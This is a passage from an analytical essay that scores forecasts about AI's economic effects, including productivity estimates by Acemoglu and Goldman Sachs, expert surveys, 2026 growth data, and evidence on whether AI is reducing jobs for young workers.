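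So the prediction stands, because the bots have matched trained people but not outperformed them. This roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that good forecasters are already close to the limit that chance sets on anyone's accuracy, so an AI that caught up would have little room to pull ahead. The bots' score rose by about 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and by one point in the next season, as we would expect near a ceiling. But one flat season is weak evidence. If the bots are several points ahead by the end of 2027, the argument will look doubtful.

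The ceiling on forecasting accuracy may also be much higher for some questions than others. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, contrasts sports results, which involve a lot of luck, with whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be able to answer the jobs question almost with certainty. The essay's prediction covers only geopolitical events, so an AI that excelled at questions like the one about jobs would not refute it.

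AI may matter even if it only matches professional forecasters, because it would make forecasts of the same quality much cheaper. The essay's test misses this effect because it measures whether AI is better than people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, noted that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An equally good bot makes it practical to ask for forecasts that nobody would have paid for before.

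### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

The strongest opposition to the essay's account of slow adoption comes from Patel (2025), who also expects slow progress in the short run. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for the fact that the models can't yet do most jobs. If they were like human workers, he argued, firms would take them on faster than they hire people. A new AI employee could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is risky because bad candidates are hard to spot, but a firm that had found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. Patel borrowed part of this argument from Steven Byrnes, who pointed to how quickly skilled immigrants find work.

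Patel's example of what is missing came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, many of which change from day to day. People are valuable because they learn these tasks as they go, without anyone building a training program for each.

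Patel also argued from revenue that the models were far from replacing knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He put the AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower, but the gap was closer to three. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, which is a thousandth of $30 trillion.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI at work, has replied that much of what makes firms work is unwritten. An AI that reads every file still won't learn which customer the boss will never refuse, or which official procedure everybody ignores. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly wrote that AI would have to learn some tasks separately in each organisation. Patel can answer that new human employees don't know these things either and pick them up within months. That answer works only if the AI learns on the job,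 which depends on its capabilities, and if colleagues confide in it as they would in a person, which depends on the firm.

Evidence from 2026 fits Patel's view best in software, where developers adopted the better models within months. But rapid adoption there also follows from Mollick's argument, because programmers had already written down most of what an agent needs to know.

Outside software, the evidence is harder for Patel to explain. OpenAI's own staff use its agents far more fully than typical customers do. This is partly because their work suits agents unusually well, but the model's abilities are the same for both groups. After the jump in capabilities, the share of American firms using AI rose steadily, with no burst, and workers saved no more time per hour of use than before.

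Patel could reply that the models got better at long, checkable tasks, while office work needs an assistant that remembers last month and doesn't fail at random. Narayanan's own tests support the point about random failures. A firm that turns down an agent because it fails unpredictably three times in ten is waiting for a better product, not being slow to adopt a finished one. Narayanan conceded something close to this in the keynote, where he wondered whether people who had little success with AI knew something about its limits that the industry did not. At least part of the lag he and Kapoor describe is therefore due to missing capability.

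The two forecasts will be hard to tell apart until models can learn on the job, when Patel expects a burst of adoption. He expects human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years, and he expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

### Does the word "normal" settle the question in advance?

Some critics think the essay reaches its conclusion by ruling out fast change at the start. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies to follow the same patterns unless there is specific evidence otherwise. They also reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and so see no need to imagine a world beyond the one they describe. The essay therefore sets aside the possibility that readers who think AI might soon improve itself most want to discuss.

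The writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, granted that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without making it continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, she writes, but nobody worried that it might start designing its own power stations. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects to the name, because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, which most people would hardly call normal.

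Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, argued the point about self-improvement in a long reply to the essay. He also disputed the claim that people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Evolution never selected for accurate forecasting, he argued, so there is no reason to think human brains are close to the best possible at it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability doesn't depend mainly on brains. They said people forecast elections better than their ancestors could because they have polls, training and computers, and AI is one more tool that improves people's abilities.

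That answer makes their view harder to refute. If we always compare AI with people using AI, the people can hardly fall far behind, since they can copy whatever it suggests. According to the essay itself, a person working with a computer in chess can do little better than defer to it. An employer in that situation would have no reason to pay for the person, even if the pair never lost to the machine.

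They replied that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however quickly a computer proposes the drug. The argument is persuasive for drugs but much less so for software, accounting or customer service, where a firm can try a new system and compare the results within a week.

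The guide describes their plans to find out sooner by turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that identifies when agents have become good enough to transform a particular field. If agents crossed that threshold and the field changed within a year or two, the argument about outside obstacles would fail for that field. A discontinuity in AI research is harder to recognise. The keynote says one could overturn the framework, but gives no figure for how much faster research would have to go.

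## Forecasts of growth and productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much AI will add to economic growth. Economists' estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth of 18 percent a year, which would double an economy in a little over four years. Most of the gap comes from a few assumptions, some of which we can already check.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

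The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. In his 2024 paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

The sum relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average saving on them. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy gains 0.1 percent. Acemoglu's version has three inputs:

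0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The 19.9 percent is the share of tasks exposed to AI, taken from a 2023 study of whether a model like GPT-4, on its own or inside other software, could halve the time a task takes. The 23 percent is the share of those tasks that firms would find worth automating within ten years, an estimate Acemoglu took from research on computer vision (software that interprets images). The 14.4 percent is the average cost saving. AI saved about 27 percent of labour costs in early experiments with call-centre staff and writing tasks, but labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks.

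Acemoglu thought even 0.66 percent was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge. When he allowed for harder work, such as diagnosing a patient, his estimate fell below 0.53 percent. His forecast for output is higher, 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because firms would also invest more.

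### The same sum with 2026 figures

The first two inputs multiply to 4.6 percent, the share of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect after ten years. American workers seem to have passed that share within two years. In the spring of 2026 they used generative AI in 6.3 percent of their work hours, and they thought it saved them time equal to another 2.2 percent. Without AI, every 100 hours of their work would have taken 102.2 hours, and the tasks they used AI for would have taken 8.5 of those, or 8.3 percent.

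The 23 percent looks like the weakest input because it is based on computer vision. A firm that wanted computer vision usually had to pay for a system built for one job, which was worthwhile only if many people did that job. A chatbot costs little and handles thousands of tasks. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving on each task is close to what workers reported, which was 2.2 hours out of 8.5, or 26 percent.

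Better models could save more. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short tasks from their professions. Some had one of 13 language models and others had none. At a fixed price per task, those with a model earned 81 percent more per minute, so they needed about 45 percent less time.

The last column of the table uses Merali's saving and two invented assumptions, that exposure doubles to 40 percent and that firms automate half of it.

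| | Acemoglu, for about 2034 | Workers' reports, spring 2026 | A higher case for 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 19.9% | | 40% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | | 50% |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Labour saved on them | 27% | 26% | 45% |
| Labour's share of their cost | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The higher case adds about half a percentage point a year. That would matter a great deal over a decade, but it is smaller than the boost computers gave the American economy after 1995.

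The 2026 column relies on workers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them. If they overestimated as much as METR's developers did in early 2025, AI would be saving them no time, and Acemoglu's figure would look too high.

Merali reran Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, which is much too high for two reasons. He left out the formula's 23 percent factor, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. He also used a speed gain where the formula needs a cost saving. He expected people with AI to work 175 percent faster by the middle of the decade, which would save 64 percent of their time. Using 64 instead of 175 lowers the result to about 7 percent, and restoring the 23 percent factor lowers it further to 1.7 percent.

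His experiment also gave reason to doubt that better models lead directly to better work. On analytical tasks, the strongest models alone scored above 6 out of 7. People who used them scored about 4.3 and did no better with the newest model than with the oldest, apparently because they made good drafts worse.

### Goldman Sachs and 7 percent of world output

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that generative AI could eventually raise world output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion a year, and raise annual American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade.

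They started from a government database of what people do in more than 900 occupations. Of its 39 kinds of work activity, they judged that AI could do 13, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. Completing tax forms for a small business is a level-4 task, and Patel later gave AI only even odds of managing it by 2028. By their estimate, AI could automate a quarter of American work. They assumed that AI would replace the 7 percent of workers for whom it could do at least half the job, and that most of them would find slightly less productive work. Another 63 percent would keep their jobs and become more productive, at the rate earlier studies had found in firms using older kinds of AI. That rate may be too high, because firms that adopt a technology early are often better run to begin with.

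The estimated boost to annual productivity growth was 0.3 percentage points assuming much weaker AI and 2.9 points assuming much stronger AI. Spreading the gains over 30 years instead of ten reduced the boost to 0.5 points. Within this model, uncertainty about capability mattered more than uncertainty about the speed of adoption.

The bank's economic forecasts were far more cautious than its headline. A boost of that size for ten years would raise world output by as much as 15 percent, but Goldman Sachs explained that its forecasts already included some gains from new technology and that underlying productivity growth was slowing. It expected AI to add 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034, with no measurable effect before 2027. The National (2023) reported in October that the bank forecast no more than 0.1 points for the years before 2027.

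### Explosive growth

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has published scenarios in which growth reaches 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calls that 25 times Acemoglu's estimate, but that figure compares one year's growth with a ten-year total. On an annual basis, the ratio is about 250.

Korinek and Acemoglu disagree about hard tasks. Acemoglu thinks AI learns well when success is easy to measure and will struggle with work like nursing or teaching, which employs a large part of the workforce. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do harder tasks as companies use more computing power. If AI becomes able to do even the hardest tasks, machines can do all the work, and the number of people no longer limits output.

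A simple model shows what 18 percent would take. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces A dollars of output a year, people reinvest a share s of that output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year. The economy then grows at

g = s × A − d

If A is 0.5, s is 0.5 and d is 0.07, growth is 18 percent. If people reinvest only 20 percent of output, which is closer to what rich countries invest now, growth is 3 percent. Full automation therefore isn't enough by itself for explosive growth. People would also have to invest far more than they do today, or the machines would have to keep getting more productive. Forecasters who expect explosive growth usually assume the machines will keep improving, because AI that does research could improve its successors.

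Leaving even a little work to people would also limit growth. If a tenth of all work still needed a person, and the economy needed every kind of work in fixed proportions, output could rise at most tenfold. If it grew 18 percent a year, it would reach that limit in 14 years.

Korinek's 18 percent is a scenario, so it has no probability attached. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2024 and gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100, if somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

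### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the fullest survey of these questions, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

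Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent.

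They then forecast economic figures for 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The growth rates are averages over the five years before each date.

| | At the time | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity, per year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
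| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

The median forecast for growth up to 2030 was about 2.5 percent in every group, compared with roughly 2 percent in most official and commercial forecasts. Even with rapid progress, no group's median came near explosive growth. The highest was the AI experts', at 5.3 percent a year by 2050. They expected unemployment of 8 percent by then, while economists expected 6 percent. Karger and colleagues attributed roughly half of the forecast fall in the number of people working or seeking work, about 10 million people, to AI.

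The most common reason economists gave for expecting highly capable AI to change so little was that useful technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on much the same history of slow adoption, so the economists' agreement with them is not independent evidence.

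The survey has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and they had classed only two of the economists as well known. The questions also came with charts of past growth, which may have pulled the answers towards past rates.

### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found instead that their respondents differed mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

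Two economists could disagree sharply about how fast AI will progress and still make nearly the same growth forecast. The economists' median forecasts were 2.0 percent growth a year with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate progress and 3.3 with rapid progress. Weighted by the probabilities they gave, these average just under 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent, and lowering the chance of slow progress by the same amount, would raise expected growth by less than 0.2 points. But when economists were asked to assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

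Karger and colleagues split the variance (a standard measure of spread) in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

The split probably overstates how much the economists disagree about economics. Each scenario combines software, robots and scientific research, and "rapid" has no upper limit. One economist might picture AI that just passes the threshold, and another might picture AI far beyond it. The calculation would treat their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although they disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because the written explanations showed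 that most people understood the scenarios in similar ways. The survey also included few people who expect explosive growth, and Cunningham's account might fit them better.

If the finding is right, economists will still disagree after a jump in AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel provides a little evidence for this. In February 2026, its members thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

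### Growth in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and it rose by 1.1 percent during the quarter itself. The annual rate was 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

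The government first estimated US third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then revised it to 4.3 percent. Much of the upward revision to investment came from new data on software prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). Statisticians divide spending on software by a price index to estimate how much software firms bought, so a lower index raises measured output without any extra spending.

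Investment in AI was one of the main causes of the growth. In the first estimate, spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and spending on software at 9.6 percent, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

A data centre adds to output before anybody uses the AI inside it, because gross domestic product counts investment when it happens. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, with $60 million going to imported chips and servers and $40 million to American builders and equipment. Statisticians add $100 million for investment and subtract $60 million for imports, so output rises by $40 million. If the company spends the same amount the next year, it adds nothing to growth, because its contribution to output is the same as the year before, and if it then stops building, it reduces growth.

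The imports are large. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) reports that trade took 3.21 percentage points off growth in the revised figures, and links this to AI companies' reliance on chips and servers from abroad. The boom may also displace other building. House building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) blames data centres for the fall, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

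Gains from using AI should appear in labour productivity, though the J-curve may hide them for some years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the past two years' range.

Workers' share of income has fallen. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The economists in the survey also expected a fall, but they used a different measure, so the two levels aren't comparable. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third. The fall in labour's share doesn't prove that AI is replacing people, because a boom in chips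 and data centres brings large profits to companies with relatively few employees, which lowers the share even if no worker loses a task to AI.

### What we can score already

| Forecast | Latest figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024: AI affects 4.6% of tasks after ten years | About 8% in spring 2026, from workers' own reports | Too low, if the reports are right |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023: AI adds at most 0.1 points to US growth before 2027 | At most 0.4 points from time saved, plus data-centre building | Probably too low |
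| Economists, 2025–26: labour productivity grows 2.0% a year up to 2030 | 2.1% | On track |
| Economists: 10.1% of work hours involve generative AI in 2030 | 6.3% in May 2026, 5.3% in August | On track |
| Economists: 61.0% of adults in the labour force by early 2030 | 62.0% in February 2026, down from 62.6% in January 2025 | Falling faster than forecast |

The Goldman row depends on what the bank meant by a boost from AI. If it meant only gains from using AI, the forecast could still be right, because workers may have overestimated the time they saved or used it for something other than extra work.

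Nobody will be able to confirm Acemoglu's 0.66 percent from national statistics, even in 2034. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, noted in a briefing for a March 2026 meeting that statisticians had cut their count of American jobs for March 2025 by 898,000. That was a little over half a percent of all jobs, so one correction changed measured output per worker by nearly as much as Acemoglu expected from ten years of AI. The data could show that he was wrong only if the true gain were several times larger than his estimate.

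Goldman's larger forecast is easier to test, because its ten-year period begins when about half of businesses use generative AI. If the share of businesses using AI keeps rising at its recent rate in the Census Bureau's series, which counts AI of any kind, it will reach half in early 2029. Labour productivity growth should then rise from about 2 percent a year to 3 percent or more. If half of American firms are using AI by 2029 and productivity is still growing at 2 percent a year in the mid-2030s, the forecast will have failed.

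## Forecasts that jobs would disappear

Most growth forecasts assume that people will keep working. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne gave many readers reason to doubt this. They estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations that machines might take over in "perhaps a decade or two", which would be between 2023 and 2033.

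### How 70 judgements became 47 percent

Frey and Osborne started from the database of occupations that Goldman Sachs used ten years later. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read what people do in 70 occupations they felt sure about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled machines could do every task, given enough data, and 0 if not. They also took nine ratings of each occupation from the database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The ratings covered handling objects in cluttered places, creativity and dealing with people, three abilities they expected machines to lack for a long time.

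A statistical program then learned from the 70 labelled occupations which ratings went with a label of 1, and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. About 65 million people worked in occupations with a probability above 70 percent, which Frey and Osborne called high-risk.

To test the program, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tried it on the rest. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it assigned the higher probability to the one labelled 1 about nine times in ten. So the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the test can't establish whether they were correct, because the program learned only from the researchers' opinions.

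Frey and Osborne's 47 percent measures exposure to automation. They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, because that also depends on wages, laws and public resistance. But they blurred the difference by writing that computers would probably replace people in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

The best-known reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne gave retail sales staff a 92 percent chance of automation, but in a survey of individual workers only 4 percent of such staff did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. When Arntz and colleagues estimated the risk worker by worker, the high-risk share of American jobs fell from 47 percent to 9 percent. They still relied on Frey and Osborne's scores for what machines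 could do, so any errors in those scores remained in their estimate.

Most of the high-risk occupations have survived so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey counted about 1.6 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2013 and about 2 million in 2023. The number of cashiers stayed near 3.3 million. Retail sales staff fell from about 4.5 million to 3.7 million, probably in large part because of online shopping, and the number of telemarketers fell by more than half. American employers had over 20 million more jobs in 2026 than in 2013.

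Frey and Osborne were less accurate about the order in which work would be automated than about particular jobs, such as telemarketers and cashiers. They expected machines to replace most transport, office and factory workers first, and creative and social work to remain hard to automate for decades. They gave conversation in plain text as an example of a hard problem, but ChatGPT made it routine nine years later. They put mathematicians at low risk because the job involves developing new principles, but AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Meanwhile, Waymo has only about 4,000 driverless cars. They also expected low-paid workers without degrees to be most at risk, but the occupations most exposed to generative AI are more likely than others to require a degree.

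### The claims of Amodei and Musk

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Only the version most people heard, without the "could", can be tested. The one-year mark passed in May 2026, and unemployment that June was 4.2 percent. The five-year mark is May 2030.

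For unemployment to rise from November's 4.0 percent to 10 percent by May 2030, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work, or some 240,000 more every month. Unemployment has risen that fast before, from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, but the cause was a financial crisis.

The two parts of Amodei's claim don't fit together well. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the total, and about 57 percent of them were in the occupations more exposed to AI when ChatGPT appeared. Fewer than 6 in every 100 workers were therefore both that young and in a more exposed occupation. If half of them lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise to about 7 percent. For it to reach 10 percent, AI would also have to displace many experienced workers, or "entry-level" would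 have to cover far more than people in their early twenties.

Amodei's position has since changed several times, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. As in the earlier radiologist calculation, employment would then stay level only if customers wanted ten times as much output. In June he said that lasting job losses might be built into the technology.

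Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with him about the present. In July McCrory wrote that AI had not materially raised American unemployment, and that workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had fared no worse on unemployment than others. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027, but he acknowledged that a much larger disruption was possible if AI began to automate innovation.

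Elon Musk made a broader prediction, with a looser date, at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025. He said work would become optional, like growing vegetables at home instead of buying them. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*, he put this "maybe" 10 or 20 years away. He expects millions of robots to bring it about (Fortune, 2026). Musk had earlier predicted that there would be more than a million robotaxis in 2020.

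The forecast that work will become "optional" is about income as well as machines. If machines did all the work but belonged to a few people, everyone else would still need an income. Work would then be unavailable rather than optional, but employment statistics would look the same in either case.

People often conflate claims about entry-level jobs, most office jobs and all jobs, although the claims have different deadlines. The claim about office jobs in the table comes from Tawil's alarmed camp. For the claims about young workers and office workers, the last column uses the payroll data, which run from November 2022 to June 2026.

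| Claim | Due | What to measure | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of entry-level office jobs go (Amodei) | May 2030 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations | Down 11% |
| Unemployment reaches 10 to 20% (Amodei) | May 2030 | Official unemployment rate | 4.0% in November 2026 |
| AI replaces a large portion of white-collar labour (the alarmed) | About 2036 | Employment at all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Up 4%, against 6% for all occupations |
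| Work becomes optional (Musk) | 2035 to 2045 | Share of adults who work, and what the others live on | 62% of adults working or looking for work in February 2026 |

The unemployment rate can miss jobs lost to AI, because someone who stopped looking for work after AI took their job would not count as unemployed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the rate fell that month although employers cut 6,000 jobs. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labour force, so a fall in the number of people looking for work is not by itself a sign that AI is taking jobs.

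### Young workers in exposed jobs

Of these claims, the one about entry-level jobs has the most evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, and the study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The 19 percent gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. Almost half of the gap is due to growth in the three less exposed groups rather than losses in the exposed ones.

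The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by just over a third of a percentage point a month. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a faster pace of about half a point a month. If these rates continued, the gap would be 36 to 43 percent in May 2030. Even then, fewer than half of the jobs would have disappeared, because the gap also grows when employment rises in other occupations.

Employers have reduced the number of young people in these jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing those already employed. Young workers in the most exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers in the least exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

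Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude use, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10 percent lower in occupations where requests to do a task were one standard deviation more common, and the link weakened steadily with age. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is responsible for the lower employment, because a general slump in office hiring would not depend on how people use a chatbot.

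### Other explanations for the gap

The payroll study describes a pattern but does not prove its cause. One way to check a rival explanation is to compare occupations it would affect similarly and see how much of the gap remains. The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25, where the gap is between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth, in firms with records going back to 2018.

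| Compared with occupations similar in | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Amount of work done from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Higher interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which weakens the idea that the end of the software hiring boom is the only cause.

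Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Controlling for it halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Employers may have become less keen on recent graduates for reasons other than AI. But AI may also be best at what universities teach, such as formal, written knowledge, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours AI as a cause.

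Employers cut hiring less in exposed occupations during the pandemic in 2020, so some of the later decline could be a correction. But by November 2022 those occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to others, and they have since fallen below it.

A general slowdown in hiring also hurts beginners most, as it did in software. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described the American labour market in December as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people usually enter them at 22 or later. A general hiring freeze would therefore hit 22-to-25-year-olds harder in those jobs than in work that people start at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21, though from a smaller sample.

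Finally, the ADP data overrepresent large firms and workers in exposed occupations. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction.

### Denmark, where researchers could see which firms used AI

If chatbots are the reason firms are cutting young staff, a firm that uses them should cut young staff more than a similar firm that doesn't. American payroll records don't identify the firms that use AI, but Danish data do. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and customer support staff. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

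Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users with changes for similar non-users. If users' pay had risen by 8 percent and non-users' by 7, for example, the estimated effect of chatbots would have been 1 percent. Comparing changes rather than levels removes any fixed advantage that users already had. The actual estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Estimates for daily users were also near zero.

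Young workers in exposed occupations fell behind in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not cut young workers more than other firms did. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the youth gap, at least up to December 2024. Danish employers can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones, so strict employment law doesn't explain the result.

The study's data stop two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so they cover chatbots that help with a task rather than agents that finish one. The American gap has widened since then. The comparison between firms is also less clear because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots for work even where the employer gave no encouragement, tools or training. If AI reduced the need for junior work equally at both kinds of firm, the comparison would not show it.

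Chatbots did change people's work in Denmark. At workplaces that encouraged their use and provided both tools and training, 93 percent of workers had used them and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

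### France, Canada and customer service

French records show the same drop in hiring without a drop in total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations that AI could easily do or assist than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people also left their jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

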